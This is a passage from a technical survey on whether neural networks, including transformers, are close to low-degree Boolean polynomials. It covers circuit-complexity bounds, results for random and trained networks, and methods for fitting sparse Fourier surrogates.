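ReLU units work equally well. Writing $(u)_+$ for the output of a ReLU unit with weighted sum $u$,

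$$x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n = 1 - 2(k)_+ + 4(k-1)_+ - 4(k-2)_+ + \cdots \pm 4(k-n+1)_+.$$

The right-hand side is a zigzag line that passes through $+1$ at every even $k$ and $-1$ at every odd $k$. Since $k = (n - x_1 - \dots - x_n)/2$, each hidden unit gives every bit a weight of $-1/2$ and has a different offset. The network has $n$ hidden units, and no output weight exceeds 4 in absolute value.

An OR of ANDs takes 524,288 ANDs to compute the parity of 20 bits, compared with 20 threshold units. Each AND has to specify every bit, because an AND that left one bit free would accept strings of both parities.

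Bounded-depth neural networks can compute parity, so low-degree Fourier concentration does not hold for them as a class. The proof for AC0 fails at the random restriction step, because the fixed inputs determine a threshold gate's output only if they outweigh all the free inputs combined.

An approximation with few terms, rather than low degree, can represent parity, which is a single product, but cryptographic results make it unlikely that such approximations exist for all bounded-depth threshold networks of polynomial size. In 1997, Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0 that are secure, even against tests that choose the inputs, if certain number-theoretic problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe. If such a function had noticeable Fourier weight at or below some fixed degree, a test could detect it by estimating those coefficients. If it had a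 large coefficient at any degree, an algorithm of Kushilevitz and Mansour could find it from chosen inputs. So, under this assumption, some of these networks have neither a low-degree approximation nor a large coefficient at any degree.

These results are about the networks that some choice of weights can produce. They don't show whether training ever produces such weights, which has to be measured.

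The circuit theorem does cover networks whose neurons have few inputs. An OR of at most $2^w$ ANDs can replace a threshold neuron with $w$ binary inputs, so a bounded-depth network is in AC0 if $w$ grows no faster than $\log n$. But the theorem is hardly needed for such a network, because the output after $L$ layers depends on at most $w^L$ inputs, so its degree is at most $w^L$. For example, each output of two layers of 3-by-3 image filters depends on 25 pixels. The degree limit no longer holds once a later layer combines values from the whole image.

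### Threshold neurons and noise

A threshold neuron computes a *halfspace*, the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs minus a constant. Halfspaces have Fourier concentration, and Yuval Peres found a short proof that uses noise sensitivity.

We place each of the $n$ input bits at random in one of $k$ buckets and write a uniform string as $x_i = z_i y_b$, where $z$ is a uniform string and $y_b$ is a random sign shared by every bit in bucket $b$. With $z$ fixed, the halfspace in the $n$ bits becomes a halfspace $g$ in the $k$ signs. If we flip the sign of one randomly chosen bucket, each original bit flips independently with probability $1/k$, which is the noise in the definition of noise sensitivity. This flips only one random input of $g$, so the output changes with probability $I[g]/k$, where $I[g]$ is the total influence of $g$. Majority has the largest total influence of all halfspaces on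 $k$ bits, about $0.8\sqrt{k}$, so the noise sensitivity at flip probability $1/k$ is at most about $0.8/\sqrt{k}$.

The weight above degree $k$ is at most three times this noise sensitivity, or about $2.4/\sqrt{k}$. This rate can't be improved in general, because majority on many inputs has weight close to $0.5/\sqrt{k}$ above degree $k$. Approximating majority with a mean squared error of 0.1 takes degree about 25, and an error of 0.01 takes degree about 2,600. The same improvement in accuracy less than doubles the degree in Tal's bound for AC0. A single neuron is thus harder to approximate to high accuracy than a small AC0 circuit, although for halfspaces much of the squared error doesn't matter if one needs only the sign.

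Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2004) extended the method to functions of several halfspaces. According to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, this gave the first polynomial-time learning algorithms for functions of any constant number of halfspaces at a fixed error. The output can change only if at least one of the $m$ halfspaces changes value, so the noise sensitivity is at most $m$ times the bound for one halfspace. The weight above degree $k$ is therefore at most about $2.4m/\sqrt{k}$, and a degree of about $5.7m^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for an error of $\varepsilon$.

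This covers every network with $m$ threshold neurons in its first hidden layer and a $\pm 1$ output. Later layers receive only the outputs of those $m$ neurons, so the number and size of later layers do not affect the bound. By the same reasoning, a threshold network that computes parity needs at least $1.25\sqrt{n}$ neurons in its first layer, however deep it is, because parity has total influence $n$ and a function of $m$ halfspaces can have at most about $0.8m\sqrt{n}$. For 784 bits, that is about 35 neurons.

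ReLU neurons fit less well because they pass on the size of the weighted sum as well as its sign. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units has at most $2^m$ patterns of active and inactive units, and for each pattern the sign of the output is the sign of one linear function. The network is therefore a function of at most $m + 2^m$ halfspaces, and the resulting bound grows exponentially with the width.

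Some special cases have better bounds. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* lists learning times that correspond to a degree of order $\log(m+1)/\varepsilon^2$ for the AND of $m$ halfspaces, and of order $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ for monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises. Any network with nonnegative weights and increasing activation functions is monotone, whatever its depth or width.

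*Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) gives a bound for functions that are true when at least $k$ of $m$ halfspaces are true, a kind of two-layer threshold network with equal output weights. At flip probability $\delta$, the noise sensitivity is of order

$$k\sqrt{\delta \log(m/k)},$$

which improves on $m\sqrt{\delta}$ when $k$ is much smaller than $m$. The idea is to reduce the problem to ORs. Suppose noise turns the output from true to false. Some halfspace then changed from true to false, and at most $k-1$ halfspaces are true afterwards. Choose a random subset of the halfspaces by including each with probability $p$. With probability at least $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, the subset contains the halfspace that changed and none of those that are true afterwards, in which case the OR of the subset changes too. Setting $p = 1/k$ makes this probability of order $1/k$. The subset has about $m/k$ members,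 and the known bound for the OR of that many halfspaces gives the logarithm.

Parity is a bad case for this formula. If $n$ is even and we replace every even-numbered unit in the threshold network above by its negation, the number of $-1$s in the input is odd exactly when at least $n/2 + 1$ of the $n$ units are on. Here $k$ is about half of $m$, and the formula is no better than adding up the halfspaces one by one.

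### Polynomial thresholds and a recent proof

If the neurons square their weighted sums, a network with $L$ hidden layers computes a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$, whatever its width. The network's yes-or-no decision is the sign of that polynomial. The sign of a polynomial of degree $m$ is a *polynomial threshold function* of degree $m$, and halfspaces are the case $m = 1$.

Gotsman and Linial conjectured in 1994 which of these functions has the largest total influence, also called average sensitivity. Their candidate is a symmetric function that changes value across the middle $m$ layers of the cube, where a layer consists of all strings with the same number of $+1$s. Its total influence is of order $m\sqrt{n}$. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) gave the first non-trivial upper bounds, and Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the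 Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, improved them to

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{O(m \log m)}\, 2^{O(m^2 \log m)}.$$

For a fixed degree, this bound has the right power of $n$, but its other factors grow very quickly with $m$. Other researchers later disproved the precise conjecture, but the weaker claim that the total influence is at most a constant times $m\sqrt{n}$ remained open.

The weaker statement is enough for Fourier concentration. In Peres's argument, fixing $z$ turns a degree-$m$ polynomial in the bits into a polynomial of degree at most $m$ in the $k$ signs. A total influence of order $m\sqrt{k}$ then gives a noise sensitivity of order $m/\sqrt{k}$, so a degree of order $m^2/\varepsilon^2$ suffices, the same order as for functions of $m$ halfspaces.

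The source now cited for this bound is *Average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*, an OpenAI preprint dated 25 September 2026. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* cites it for the time needed to learn polynomial thresholds, and *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also lists it as a reference. Grebennikov (2026) writes in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* that OpenAI's proof establishes the bound of order $m\sqrt{n}$ and uses ideas roughly similar to his own, plus several additional ingredients.

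That is weaker than a published independent check. The preprint is one of a collection of manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could contain issues. Neither article identifies which manuscripts have formal proofs or needed correction. For now it seems right to treat the polynomial-threshold bound as a claimed theorem, with some support from a mathematician who works on the same problem.

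Grebennikov's own result is more reliable. GPT-6 Pro, another OpenAI model, found the argument, and he checked it and rewrote it from scratch. The result concerns functions $f = p/q$, where $p$ and $q$ are polynomials of degree at most $d$ and $q$ is never zero on $\pm 1$ inputs. Multiplication by $f$ can be written as a matrix in the Fourier basis. The entry in row $S$ and column $T$ is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ for the set of inputs that belong to exactly one of $S$ and $T$. For each $k$, one block of this matrix consists of the rows of degree above $k$ and the columns of degree at most $k$.

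The block has low rank. If $h$ has degree at most $k-d$, then $qh$ has degree at most $k$, and multiplying it by $f$ gives $ph$, also of degree at most $k$. The block therefore sends every such $qh$ to zero, and its rank is at most the number of products with degrees from $k-d+1$ to $k$. The sum of the squared entries is at most this rank times the square of the largest value of $|f|$. Adding up the blocks for all $k$ counts each product at most $d$ times and gives

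$$\sum_S \lambda_{|S|}\, \hat f(S)^2 \;\le\; d \cdot \max_x |f(x)|^2, \qquad \lambda_j \approx 0.4\sqrt{j}.$$

If $f$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, its weight above degree $k$ is therefore at most about $2.5d/\sqrt{k}$. This bound applies to networks with bounded real-valued outputs, such as one that squares its weighted sums and divides by a total at the end. Grebennikov remarks that the inequality does not appear strong enough to prove the corresponding bound for signs of polynomials.

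### Which transformers are in AC0

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use *attention*, in which each position in a text computes scores for other positions and takes a weighted average of their values. Several theorems place idealised transformers in AC0 or TC0, depending on how the model computes the average and how many bits it uses for each number. These theorems all assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input length $n$ grows.

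In *unique hard attention*, each position copies only the value with the highest score. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proves that transformers with this kind of attention recognise only languages in AC0. After a fixed number of layers, each value depends on a fixed number of input symbols and their positions, which take about $\log n$ bits to record for an input of length $n$. Small circuits of constant depth can then look up and compare the values. The same paper shows that transformers that average over tied positions can compute majority, which is not in AC0.

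Ordinary models use *softmax attention*, which gives every position a positive weight. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that these transformers are in TC0 if each number has on the order of $\log n$ bits. This is enough precision for counting. A position that gives equal weight to all $n$ inputs obtains the fraction $k/n$ of bits equal to $-1$, and a feed-forward layer of $n$ units can then compute parity from this fraction using the ReLU formula above. Membership in TC0 therefore does not guarantee low-degree structure.

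*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) showed that constant-precision transformers, which store each number in a fixed number of bits, are in AC0. These transformers round after every addition, so a running total eventually stops growing. Rounded addition also preserves order, meaning that the larger of two totals stays at least as large as the other when the same number is added to both. Li and co-authors proved that a process with this property cannot keep track of a count modulo 2 or any other number, and that AC0 circuits can simulate it.

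| Attention | Bits per number | Class | Does the AC0 theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | any | AC0 | yes |
| Softmax | order $\log n$ | TC0 | no |
| Softmax | fixed as $n$ grows | AC0 | yes |

When the theorem applies to a network, it assumes that the bits encoding the tokens are drawn uniformly. If each token has its own $b$-bit code and every code is in use, the tokens are then independent and equally likely. The theorem also covers only a single pass through the network. Li and co-authors show that a transformer that writes $T$ intermediate tokens before answering can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates.

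The constant-precision result probably does not describe actual models. Its proof lets the input grow while the set of representable numbers stays the same, and the circuit can depend on that set in any way. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, which is more than the number of tokens in a typical input. A model that adds in this format can therefore count its whole input, so the distinction between fixed and logarithmic precision matters little at practical lengths.

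### The bound in numbers

Suppose, despite all this, that an AND-OR circuit of depth 3 with $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, computes the same function as a network. For an error of 0.01, Tal's degree without its constant factor is

$$(\log_2 2^{20})^2 \cdot \log_2 100 \;\approx\; 400 \times 6.6,$$

or about 2,650. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, and no function of 784 bits has a degree above 784. The bound is therefore true of every function on such images and gives no information about this one. With the constant included, it comes to about 20 billion.

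| Depth | Gates | Degree for error 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2^{20}$ | 133 |
| 3 | $2^{20}$ | 2,650 |
| 4 | $2^{20}$ | 53,000 |
| 10 | $2^{40}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ |

At depth 3, the degree calculated without the theorem's constants falls below 784, the number of pixels, only for circuits with fewer than about 1,900 gates. A single layer of 100 neurons connected to every pixel already has 78,400 weights. At depth 2, the calculated degree is only 133, but a polynomial of that degree in 784 bits can have more than $10^{150}$ terms.

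The bound for threshold neurons becomes uninformative almost as quickly. For an error of 0.1, it gives a degree of about 570 for one neuron and 2,300 for a first layer of two. But the majority function, which a single neuron can compute, needs a degree of only about 25 for the same error. So a bound above the number of inputs is not evidence that a particular network lacks a low-degree approximation.

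## Evidence that random and trained networks are close to low-degree polynomials

Bounded-depth networks can compute parity, so if a network is close to a low-degree polynomial, this must be due to its weights. There are theorems for networks with random weights, which is how training starts, and one of them covers correlated inputs as well as uniform ones. The evidence for trained networks is mostly experimental, and nearly all of it comes from uniform bits or Gaussian vectors.

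### Networks with random weights

*Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proved that most fully connected networks of constant depth are close to polynomials of constant degree. "Most" here means most networks whose weights are drawn by Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing starting weights. Each weight of a neuron with $m$ inputs is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. The activation function can be any function of bounded slope, scaled so that its mean squared value on a standard Gaussian input is 1.

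For any fixed string $x$ of $n$ bits, a neuron in the first layer receives $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Over the random choice of weights, this sum is Gaussian with variance $n \cdot (1/n) = 1$, because every $x_i^2$ is 1, so it has the same distribution for every string. Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under this distribution, as products of bits are under uniform inputs, so the best approximation of $\sigma$ by a polynomial of degree $q$ is its Hermite expansion without the terms of degree above $q$. Daniely and colleagues keep the weights and replace $\sigma$ in every neuron with a rescaled version of this truncation. With $h$ hidden layers, the resulting "shadow network" computes a polynomial of degree $q^h$, since each layer multiplies the degree by $q$.

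For one hidden layer, the expected squared error of the unscaled truncation is exactly the Hermite weight that it drops. With ReLU units and no offsets, this gives:

| Degree of the polynomial | Mean squared error, as a share of the mean squared output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.5% |

A random ReLU network with one hidden layer is thus nearly quadratic.

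With more layers, the argument needs the layers to be wide. The mean squared activation then stays close to 1, and neurons in the next layer again receive nearly standard Gaussian inputs. But the shadow network also passes on its own errors, and the bound takes a square root at every layer. If $L$ is the largest slope of $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon_\sigma(q)$ is the dropped Hermite weight, the expected error is at most

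$$14\,(L+1)^2\, \varepsilon_\sigma(q)^{1/2^h}.$$

For any activation of bounded slope, $\varepsilon_\sigma(q)$ is at most $L^2/q$. With two hidden layers of ReLU units and an error of 0.1, this bound gives a degree of about $10^{26}$, which is useless in practice. Some smooth activations need a much lower degree. For the S-shaped error function erf, $\varepsilon_\sigma(q)$ is at most $2^{-q}$, and the required degree grows only as the $h$-th power of the logarithm of 1/error. Neither degree depends on the number of inputs or neurons, as long as the layers are wider than some constant, whereas the AC0 bound grows with the size of the circuit.

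The theorem holds for any input distribution on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{n}$. All strings of $\pm 1$ bits lie on this sphere, so the theorem covers correlated bits too. The bound holds for each string separately, on average over the weights, so it also holds on average over any distribution of strings.

However, the theorem requires the weights to be independent of the inputs. Daniely and colleagues cite an earlier result that random networks are hard to learn when an adversary picks the input distribution after seeing the weights. A low-degree approximation would make learning easy, so one cannot exist for every such distribution. Training also breaks the independence because it adjusts the weights to the data, so the theorem gives no guarantee for trained networks.

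### The weight at each degree

Yang and Salman calculated how random networks distribute their Fourier weight under uniform bits in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019). As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the outputs at different strings become jointly Gaussian. The covariance between the outputs at two strings $x$ and $y$, called the *kernel*, depends only on the number of positions where $x$ and $y$ agree. Yang and Salman show that the products $\chi_S$ are eigenfunctions of any such kernel. The random network's Fourier coefficients are therefore independent Gaussians with mean 0, and the variance $\mu_k$ of each coefficient depends only on the degree $k$ of its product.

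So no product stands out from the others of the same degree. On 784 bits, the quadratic that approximates a random ReLU network has about 308,000 terms, and nearly all of them are pairs whose coefficients have the same typical size. A person can't interpret this quadratic, even though it approximates the network closely.

Valle-Pérez and co-authors argued in 2018 that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. They drew random weights, turned the network's output on every 7-bit string into a yes or no, and counted how often each function came up. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, so a repeat is very unlikely without a strong bias. Yang and Salman tested the claim by repeating the experiment with 10,000 random networks, each with two hidden layers of 40 neurons. With ReLU units, a single function came up in more than 10% of the draws.

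The kernel for infinitely wide ReLU networks with the same settings explains why, since its constant term accounts for more than 80% of the variance. The apparent general preference for simple functions was largely a preference for nearly constant ones.

With erf units, the bias depended on the size of the weights. At a weight variance four times the Xavier value, all 10,000 draws gave different functions. For a 32-layer network of this kind without offsets, the even-degree coefficients vanish and the odd-degree ones all have the same variance. On 7 bits, the expected Fourier weight is then 7/64 at degree 1, 35/64 at degree 3, 21/64 at degree 5 and 1/64 at degree 7, so a cubic approximation leaves out about a third of the weight. This is consistent with the theorem for random networks, because larger weights act like a steeper activation, and the bound weakens with both slope and depth.

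For all fully connected networks in this limit, Yang and Salman proved the weaker statement that $\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \dots$ and $\mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \dots$. But these inequalities compare single products, and there are many more products of high degree than of low degree, so most of the weight can still be at high degrees.

### What training learns first

The term "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), which studied ReLU networks with continuous inputs. It found that gradient descent fits the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. It also found that rapid variation becomes easier to learn when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface with a complicated shape, so the bias depends on the input distribution in this setting too.

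For bits, a kernel calculation gives a similar result with degree in place of frequency. In a very wide network whose weights barely move during training, gradient descent changes the output as if the network were a linear model. The relevant kernel is the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes the training of all layers, and its eigenvalues $\mu_k$ again depend only on degree. If the network trains on all uniform strings with learning rate $\alpha$, each step multiplies the remaining error in a degree-$k$ coefficient by

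$$1 - 2\alpha\mu_k.$$

Training diverges unless $\alpha$ is below one over the largest eigenvalue, which stays roughly constant as $n$ grows. Yang and Salman show that $\mu_k$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-k}$. The number of steps needed to learn a degree-$k$ coefficient therefore grows in proportion to $n^k$. On 128 bits, each additional degree multiplies the training time by about 128, apart from constants that depend on the architecture.

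The amount of data separately limits the degree of the functions a network can learn. Yang and Salman note that 576 inputs, the size of a small image, have about $5 \times 10^{11}$ products of degree 5, whereas ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, has about 15 million images. A network in this regime could not learn a generic function of degree 5 from so few examples.

To test these predictions, Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks of ordinary width on polynomials of a single degree in 128 uniform bits. Networks usually reached a lower error when the kernel gave the target's degree a larger share of the variance, but the relationship was loose. Deeper networks did better at higher degrees, up to an optimal depth beyond which adding layers made them worse. They also found an optimal depth for two sets of real images, but this isn't evidence about the degree of the trained networks.

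### Sensitivity in transformers

Researchers who study transformers usually measure sensitivity rather than Fourier coefficients, because they can estimate it by flipping bits. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) defines sensitivity as the probability that flipping one random bit of a uniformly random string changes the output. This equals the total influence divided by $n$. A sensitivity of 0.1 on 40 bits therefore means the Fourier weight has an average degree of 4, with at most half of it above degree 8. A function chosen at random from all Boolean functions has sensitivity close to 1/2.

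Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. They first sampled untrained networks, mostly on strings of 20 bits, and estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 uniformly random strings. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With Xavier initialisation, both had low sensitivity, though that of transformers was somewhat lower.

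They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 uniform strings of 40 bits with random labels, until the networks fitted every label. They used 20 such datasets and 100 runs for each architecture. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures but ended much lower in the transformers. Because the labels were random, a pattern in them cannot explain this difference. The experiment is good evidence that transformers and LSTMs differ, but weaker evidence that a transformer is close to a polynomial short enough to read, since a function can be much less sensitive than an LSTM and still have an average degree of several bits.

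The same group found that an adapted version of sensitivity also rises during training on two datasets of film reviews. But the formula that connects sensitivity to Fourier degree does not apply to text, because it assumes that the inputs are uniformly random bits.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, cite work by Hahn and Rofin (2024) and Vasudeva and co-authors (2025) as further theoretical and experimental evidence that transformers prefer low-sensitivity functions. Their own experiments show that noise in the training data can have a similar effect. They drew a uniform string $x$, labelled it with $f(x)$, and gave the network a copy of $x$ in which each bit had flipped with probability $p$. The best possible prediction from the noisy copy is the sign of

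$$\sum_S (1-2p)^{|S|}\, \hat f(S)\, \chi_S.$$

At $p = 0.1$, the noise reduces a degree-1 coefficient to 80% of its size and a degree-4 coefficient to 41%. The best predictor is therefore often less sensitive than $f$. When $f$ was a random function of a few of the bits, transformers typically reached nearly optimal accuracy on noisy strings but did not recover $f$. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the noise combined with the transformers' own bias. So if a network trained on noisy data has low degree, its architecture is not necessarily the reason.

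### Learning sparse parities

A *sparse parity* is the product of a few of the input bits. Like full parity, it has no useful approximation of lower degree. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on functions of a few bits, including parities of 4 bits out of 40. They report that the transformers generalised almost perfectly, even when some training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs overfitted.

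This success shows that linear and pairwise terms are not always enough to approximate a network. It is still consistent with Fourier concentration in general, since all the weight of the target is at degree 4. A degree-3 surrogate would capture nothing of such a network, and a degree-4 surrogate would have to include the right product out of 91,390 candidates.

Networks also learn these functions unreliably. Peters and colleagues trained 300 networks of each architecture, with varied starting weights and settings, on parities of 4 bits out of 20. They counted a run as successful if the network reached 95% accuracy on noiseless strings. With noisy inputs, a large fraction of runs failed for both architectures, although transformers succeeded more often. The input distribution matters too. According to *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022),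 earlier work showed that gradient descent on two-layer networks can learn parities of a few bits under certain distributions, whereas linear methods cannot learn them efficiently.

The difficulty comes partly from a weak initial signal. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) estimate that a random starting direction in $m$ dimensions has a squared overlap of about $m^{-k}$ with a fixed component of degree $k$. For a degree-4 component on 40 bits, the squared overlap is about one part in 2.6 million.

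### Building high degrees from low-degree steps

Depth can avoid this problem. Dandi and colleagues describe a simplified form of training in which each layer learns only low-degree features of the previous layer. Let $z$ be the current representation of an input and $y$ its label. The procedure for each layer is as follows.

1. Average the matrix $y\, z z^\top$ over the training examples.
2. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. These are the directions whose squared activation correlates most strongly with the label.
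3. Project $z$ onto these directions, along with the direction of strongest linear correlation, and pass the result through a random nonlinear layer to obtain the next representation.

The procedure is derived from gradient descent in a limit where the initial weights are very small, and much smaller in each layer than in the one before. "Low degree" refers to degree in the current representation, not the original input. A quadratic function of quadratic features has degree 4 in the input, and the degree can keep doubling with each layer.

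The solvable example uses $d$ independent Gaussian inputs. The label depends on a quadratic function of about $\sqrt{d}$ hidden variables, each a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. A method with fixed features needs on the order of $d^4$ training examples to do better than guessing, while the layered procedure needs somewhat more than $d^{2.5}$. For $d = 100$, that is $10^8$ compared with $10^5$. In simulations with $d$ between 80 and 140, the error dropped at about the predicted number of examples.

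Dandi and colleagues also tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the task was to tell animals from vehicles. The procedure matched or beat ordinary gradient descent when there was little data or gradient descent had run for only a few steps, but gradient descent later overtook it. The features that gradient descent learned also came to overlap with those of the procedure. This is one of the few results from real images, but it concerns early training and does not show that the trained network has low degree in the pixels.

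*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of a target function on uniform bits with very high degree. The function is a weighted sum of products of neighbouring bits, taken in groups of two, four, eight and so on, up to the product of all $n$ bits. Each group size forms a level, and all levels have the same total weight. With 1,024 bits, the function has only 1,023 terms, spread over ten levels. Six of those levels have degree 32 or more, so any polynomial of degree below 32 misses 60% of the weight.

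Ren and colleagues prove that a network with about $\log_2 n$ layers can learn this function in polynomial time. The first layer finds the pairs, the second multiplies pairs to find the groups of four, and so on. The levels below the top are essential because they show which products to try next, which the product of all $n$ bits alone would not. The training method, designed for the proof, fits one layer at a time and discards unused products. The theorem therefore shows that efficient learning of high-degree functions is possible, but not that standard training achieves it.

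If networks build their outputs from low-degree steps, the degree of each step may be a better measure of complexity than the degree of the whole function. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) assume that $d$ hidden bits generate the observed data, and they measure a network's complexity by the sum of the degrees of the functions it composes. A network has a *low-degree bias* if it minimises this sum.

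Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single task, computing the answer directly never requires a higher total degree than first recovering the hidden bits. With many tasks, the network needs to recover the bits only once, which adds at most $d^2$ to the total degree. Recovery therefore gives a lower total if it reduces the tasks' combined degree by more than $d^2$. With ten hidden bits, for example, 101 tasks are enough if recovery lowers the degree of each by one. Under further assumptions, they prove that a network with this low-degree bias recovers the hidden variables up to a simple transformation.

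Zhang and colleagues assume the low-degree bias in these theorems and rely on earlier work, including that of Bhattamishra and colleagues, for evidence that networks have it. That evidence concerns sensitivity, which differs slightly from the exact degree that Zhang and colleagues use. A coefficient of one in a million at degree 20 raises the exact degree as much as a large one would, but barely affects sensitivity. Their hidden bits can have any distribution that gives every string a positive probability. The observed strings may be only a small subset of the possible strings, and their measure then also depends on how the network behaves on inputs absent from training.

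### Weight size

Ren and colleagues also prove a result for networks of constant depth and polynomial width with smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid or GELU. It applies to trained networks because it only requires that the weights not be too large, however they were obtained. If the *operator norm* of each weight matrix (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) is at most $C$, then the network is close, when the input bits are uniformly random, to a polynomial whose degree is at most a fixed power of $C \log n$.

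The proof replaces each activation with a polynomial that matches it on an interval. When the input bits are uniform, a neuron's input is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it rarely strays far from its average and a short interval is enough. But a polynomial can be enormous outside its interval, and later layers amplify the error. Ren and colleagues therefore choose the intervals from the last layer backwards, making each earlier interval wide enough that inputs fall outside it too rarely to matter.

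A smooth network of constant depth can thus compute parity only if its weights grow with the number of inputs. In the parity network with one hidden layer, each of $n$ hidden units gives every bit a weight of $-1/2$, so the layer's weight matrix has operator norm $n/2$, or 392 for 784 bits. The ReLU units are not smooth, but smoothing their corners does not change the weights. Xavier initialisation keeps the operator norms bounded as the network grows, if neighbouring layers have similar widths, so training would have to increase them greatly for the network to compute parity.

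As with the circuit theorem, the constants make the result uninformative at practical sizes. For one hidden layer, the degree bound contains the factor $(\log n)^{12}$, which is about 8 billion for 784 bits. The theorem also requires the norms to be at most $n^{1/512}$, which is about 1.01 for 784 bits. It does establish how degree, weight size and depth are related as $n$ grows.

This proof depends on the inputs being uniformly distributed. For example, suppose a neuron has 784 weights of 1/28 each, so its weight vector has norm 1. On uniform bits, its weighted sum is usually between −3 and 3, but when all the bits are equal, the sum is 28 or −28, where a polynomial fitted to the shorter interval can be very inaccurate. If the weights are random, their signs are unrelated to any string chosen in advance, so the same string typically gives a sum of magnitude about 1. Training can make the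 sum large again by aligning the weights with patterns common in the data.

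## How a low-degree surrogate is fitted to a trained network and read

A surrogate for a particular trained network has to be fitted, because the theorems so far do not produce one. This means evaluating the network on a set of inputs, solving for the polynomial's coefficients, and measuring how well the polynomial predicts the network's output. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the network's output. A perfect fit scores 1, and the best constant scores 0. On uniform bits, by Parseval's identity, $1 - R^2$ equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients divided by the network's total Fourier weight above degree 0.

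Depending on the method, the polynomial's variables can be the network's input bits, bits that record which parts of a particular input are kept, or real numbers such as pixel brightnesses.

### Finding a few large coefficients

The low-degree algorithm estimates every coefficient up to some degree, which takes too long for hundreds of inputs. If only a few coefficients are large and we can choose the query strings, we can find those coefficients much faster. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure in detail.

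1. Pick eight random subsets of the inputs, each containing about half of them. Treat each subset as a switch that flips the sign of every input in it.
2. Start from a base string and evaluate the network at all $2^8 = 256$ settings of the switches.
3. Compute the Fourier expansion of the output as a function of the eight switches. A product $\chi_S$ changes sign with a switch if that switch flips an odd number of the inputs in $S$. All products that respond to the same switches therefore add up to a single coefficient, which we can think of as a bin.
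4. Repeat from other base strings. Flipping input $i$ in the base string reverses the sign of a bin if its one large product contains $x_i$, and has almost no effect otherwise. The pattern of signs identifies the product.
5. Subtract the terms found so far from their bins and look again.

Two large products can land in the same bin, so Kang and colleagues use three independent sets of switches. They choose the base strings from an error-correcting code, so identifying products of at most $t$ inputs takes about $t \log_2 n$ base strings, rather than the $n$ extra ones needed to flip one input at a time. With $t = 5$, the total is about $3 \cdot 256 \cdot 5 \cdot \log_2 n$ queries. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 38,000 queries to search more than 8 trillion products of five or fewer inputs.

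Every switch flips a random half of the inputs, so each query string with at least one switch on is uniformly random taken by itself. The procedure therefore recovers coefficients under the uniform distribution.

Kang and colleagues say that recovering Fourier coefficients from bins can fail when the spectrum is not sparse. In a random ReLU network on 784 bits, for example, each of 256 bins would hold about 1,200 pair coefficients of similar size, so no bin would have one dominant term.

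### Shapley values from a fitted expansion

In *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) apply sparse recovery to a network's own input bits. This gives one polynomial with $k$ terms for the whole network, which they use to explain individual predictions.

The explanations are *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the inputs. To explain the output at a string $x^*$, we compare it with a background string $x$ from the training data. We change the bits of $x$ to those of $x^*$ one at a time, in random order, and record how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all orders and a set of background strings. Computing it directly involves exponentially many combinations of inputs.

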